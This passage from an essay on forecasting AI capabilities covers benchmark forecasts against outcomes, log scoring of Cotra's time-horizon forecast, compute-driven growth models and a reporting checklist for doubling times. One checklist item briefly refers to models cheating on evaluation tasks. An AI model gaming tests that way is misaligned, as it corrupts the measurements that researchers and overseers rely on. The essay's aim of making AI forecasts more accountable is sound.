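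They also published forecasts in February 2025 for January 2026, using a close relative of that method, with ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers as the measure of ability. Two of them can be compared with the best scores from around that time:

| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple scaffold | Forecast with the best scaffolds | Best score around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
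| CyBench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

One forecast was six points too high and the other 16 points too low. The first was probably too high because Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could rise to 100%, but faulty tasks put the practical ceiling of SWE-bench Verified at about 84%. The second may have been too low partly because they left out the growing use of computing power while models work, which they had warned might make their forecasts too low.

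Forecasts of a range need a different kind of score, one that rewards both accuracy and honest uncertainty. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. One such rule is the logarithmic score:

score = −ln(probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome)

Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means that one forecast gave the outcome 2.7 times as much probability density as another. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how it works. Her 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles were 15, 24 and 40 hours, which is close to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. Suppose the horizon turns out to be 80 hours, as Faisal's figures would imply:

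| Forecast made from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours | Median | Standard deviation, in doublings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, 207 days per doubling | 19 hours | 0.84 | 3.7 |
| Cotra | 24 hours | 0.84 | 2.9 |
| Cotra's median with twice the width | 24 hours | 1.68 | 2.0 |
| METR's trend since 2023, 131 days per doubling | 42 hours | 0.84 | 1.4 |

Cotra's judgement that growth might have sped up would beat the long-run trend, a simple baseline of the kind every forecast should have to beat. A wider range would also have helped her, but if the outcome had been exactly 24 hours, it would have scored worse, at 1.4 instead of 0.7.

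The trend since 2023 performs best, but we picked it after most of the year had passed. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fixing the start date, the rule for which models count and the baseline before they look at the results, and by publishing all three with the forecast. One forecast also proves little, because a forecaster with a good method will sometimes be unlucky. It takes dozens of resolved forecasts to see whether 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI forecasting does not yet have such a record. It recommends that people independent of the AI companies test influential forecasting models and compare their predictions with what happens.

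### Forecast the drivers too

A trend line assumes that whatever drove growth in the past will continue to do so. Modelling the drivers makes that assumption visible. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two inputs, the computing power used to train a model and the quality of the training methods. They assume that companies find better methods by running experiments, which also take computing power. If time horizons and computing power have both grown at steady rates, then the two growth rates are proportional:

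future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

All three growth rates are logarithmic, like doublings per month. If computing power grows half as fast, horizons double half as often.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone takes longer to reach and so more of the progress towards it happens during the slow period.

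Under the same rule, if budgets stopped rising, so that training compute grew 1.49-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, a doubling time of 4.7 months would lengthen to about 19 months.

The new assumptions are at least as debatable as the old one. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not researchers' time, limits the search for better methods. This rules out a future in which AI researchers speed up progress without more hardware. They also assume that horizons grow as a fixed power of effective computing power. They checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in the computing power used to train them. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

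A more serious problem is that METR's trend seems to have sped up around 2024, while their argument depends on a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same trend, draws the opposite conclusion from the speed-up, which is that companies can find new ways to raise capabilities, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that use a small part of their training compute. Its author still expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but Faisal's figures suggest it had not begun by the autumn of 2026.

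For short forecasts, data on drivers such as training compute may add little. Pimpale and colleagues got a typical error of 8.2 points with their best method based on release dates and 10.5 with their best method based on training compute. The reason can be seen in older technologies, where Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grew exponentially, so a law based on production and a law based on time made nearly the same predictions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of the two laws was too optimistic, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount. So if a trend line and a driver-based forecast agree, that is only weak evidence for either.

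A trend line and a driver-based forecast give different predictions when the driver's trend changes. A forecaster who expects spending to keep growing until 2028 can use a trend line until then, and should switch to a driver-based forecast for later years. That forecast needs a range for future spending, because OpenAI's projections are a company's plans and could be too high or too low.

### What a published doubling time should report

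Anyone who publishes a doubling time for AI capabilities should give readers enough to recalculate it and to notice when it stops holding:

- the kind of work, the number of tasks at each length, and how many of the human times somebody measured rather than estimated
- the success rate that defines the horizon, with results for at least one other rate
- the token budget, scaffold and number of attempts, and whether they were the same for every model
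- every model tested, its release date and horizon, and the rule that decided which ones count as frontier
- the start and end of the time window, when the researchers chose it, and the doubling times for other reasonable windows
- which models came too close to the limit of the suite, and whether the fit treated their horizons as lower bounds
- how the researchers dealt with cheating and with tasks whose solutions are public, and how much the result changes under other choices
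- the growth rate with a standard error, and which sources of error it includes (tasks, models, human times, or the shape of the curve)
- a plot of how hard tasks are for models against how long they take people, as Fithian recommends
- if the number is meant as a forecast, a prediction interval for a named date, the assumptions about spending and training methods, the baseline it should beat, and the rule and date for scoring it
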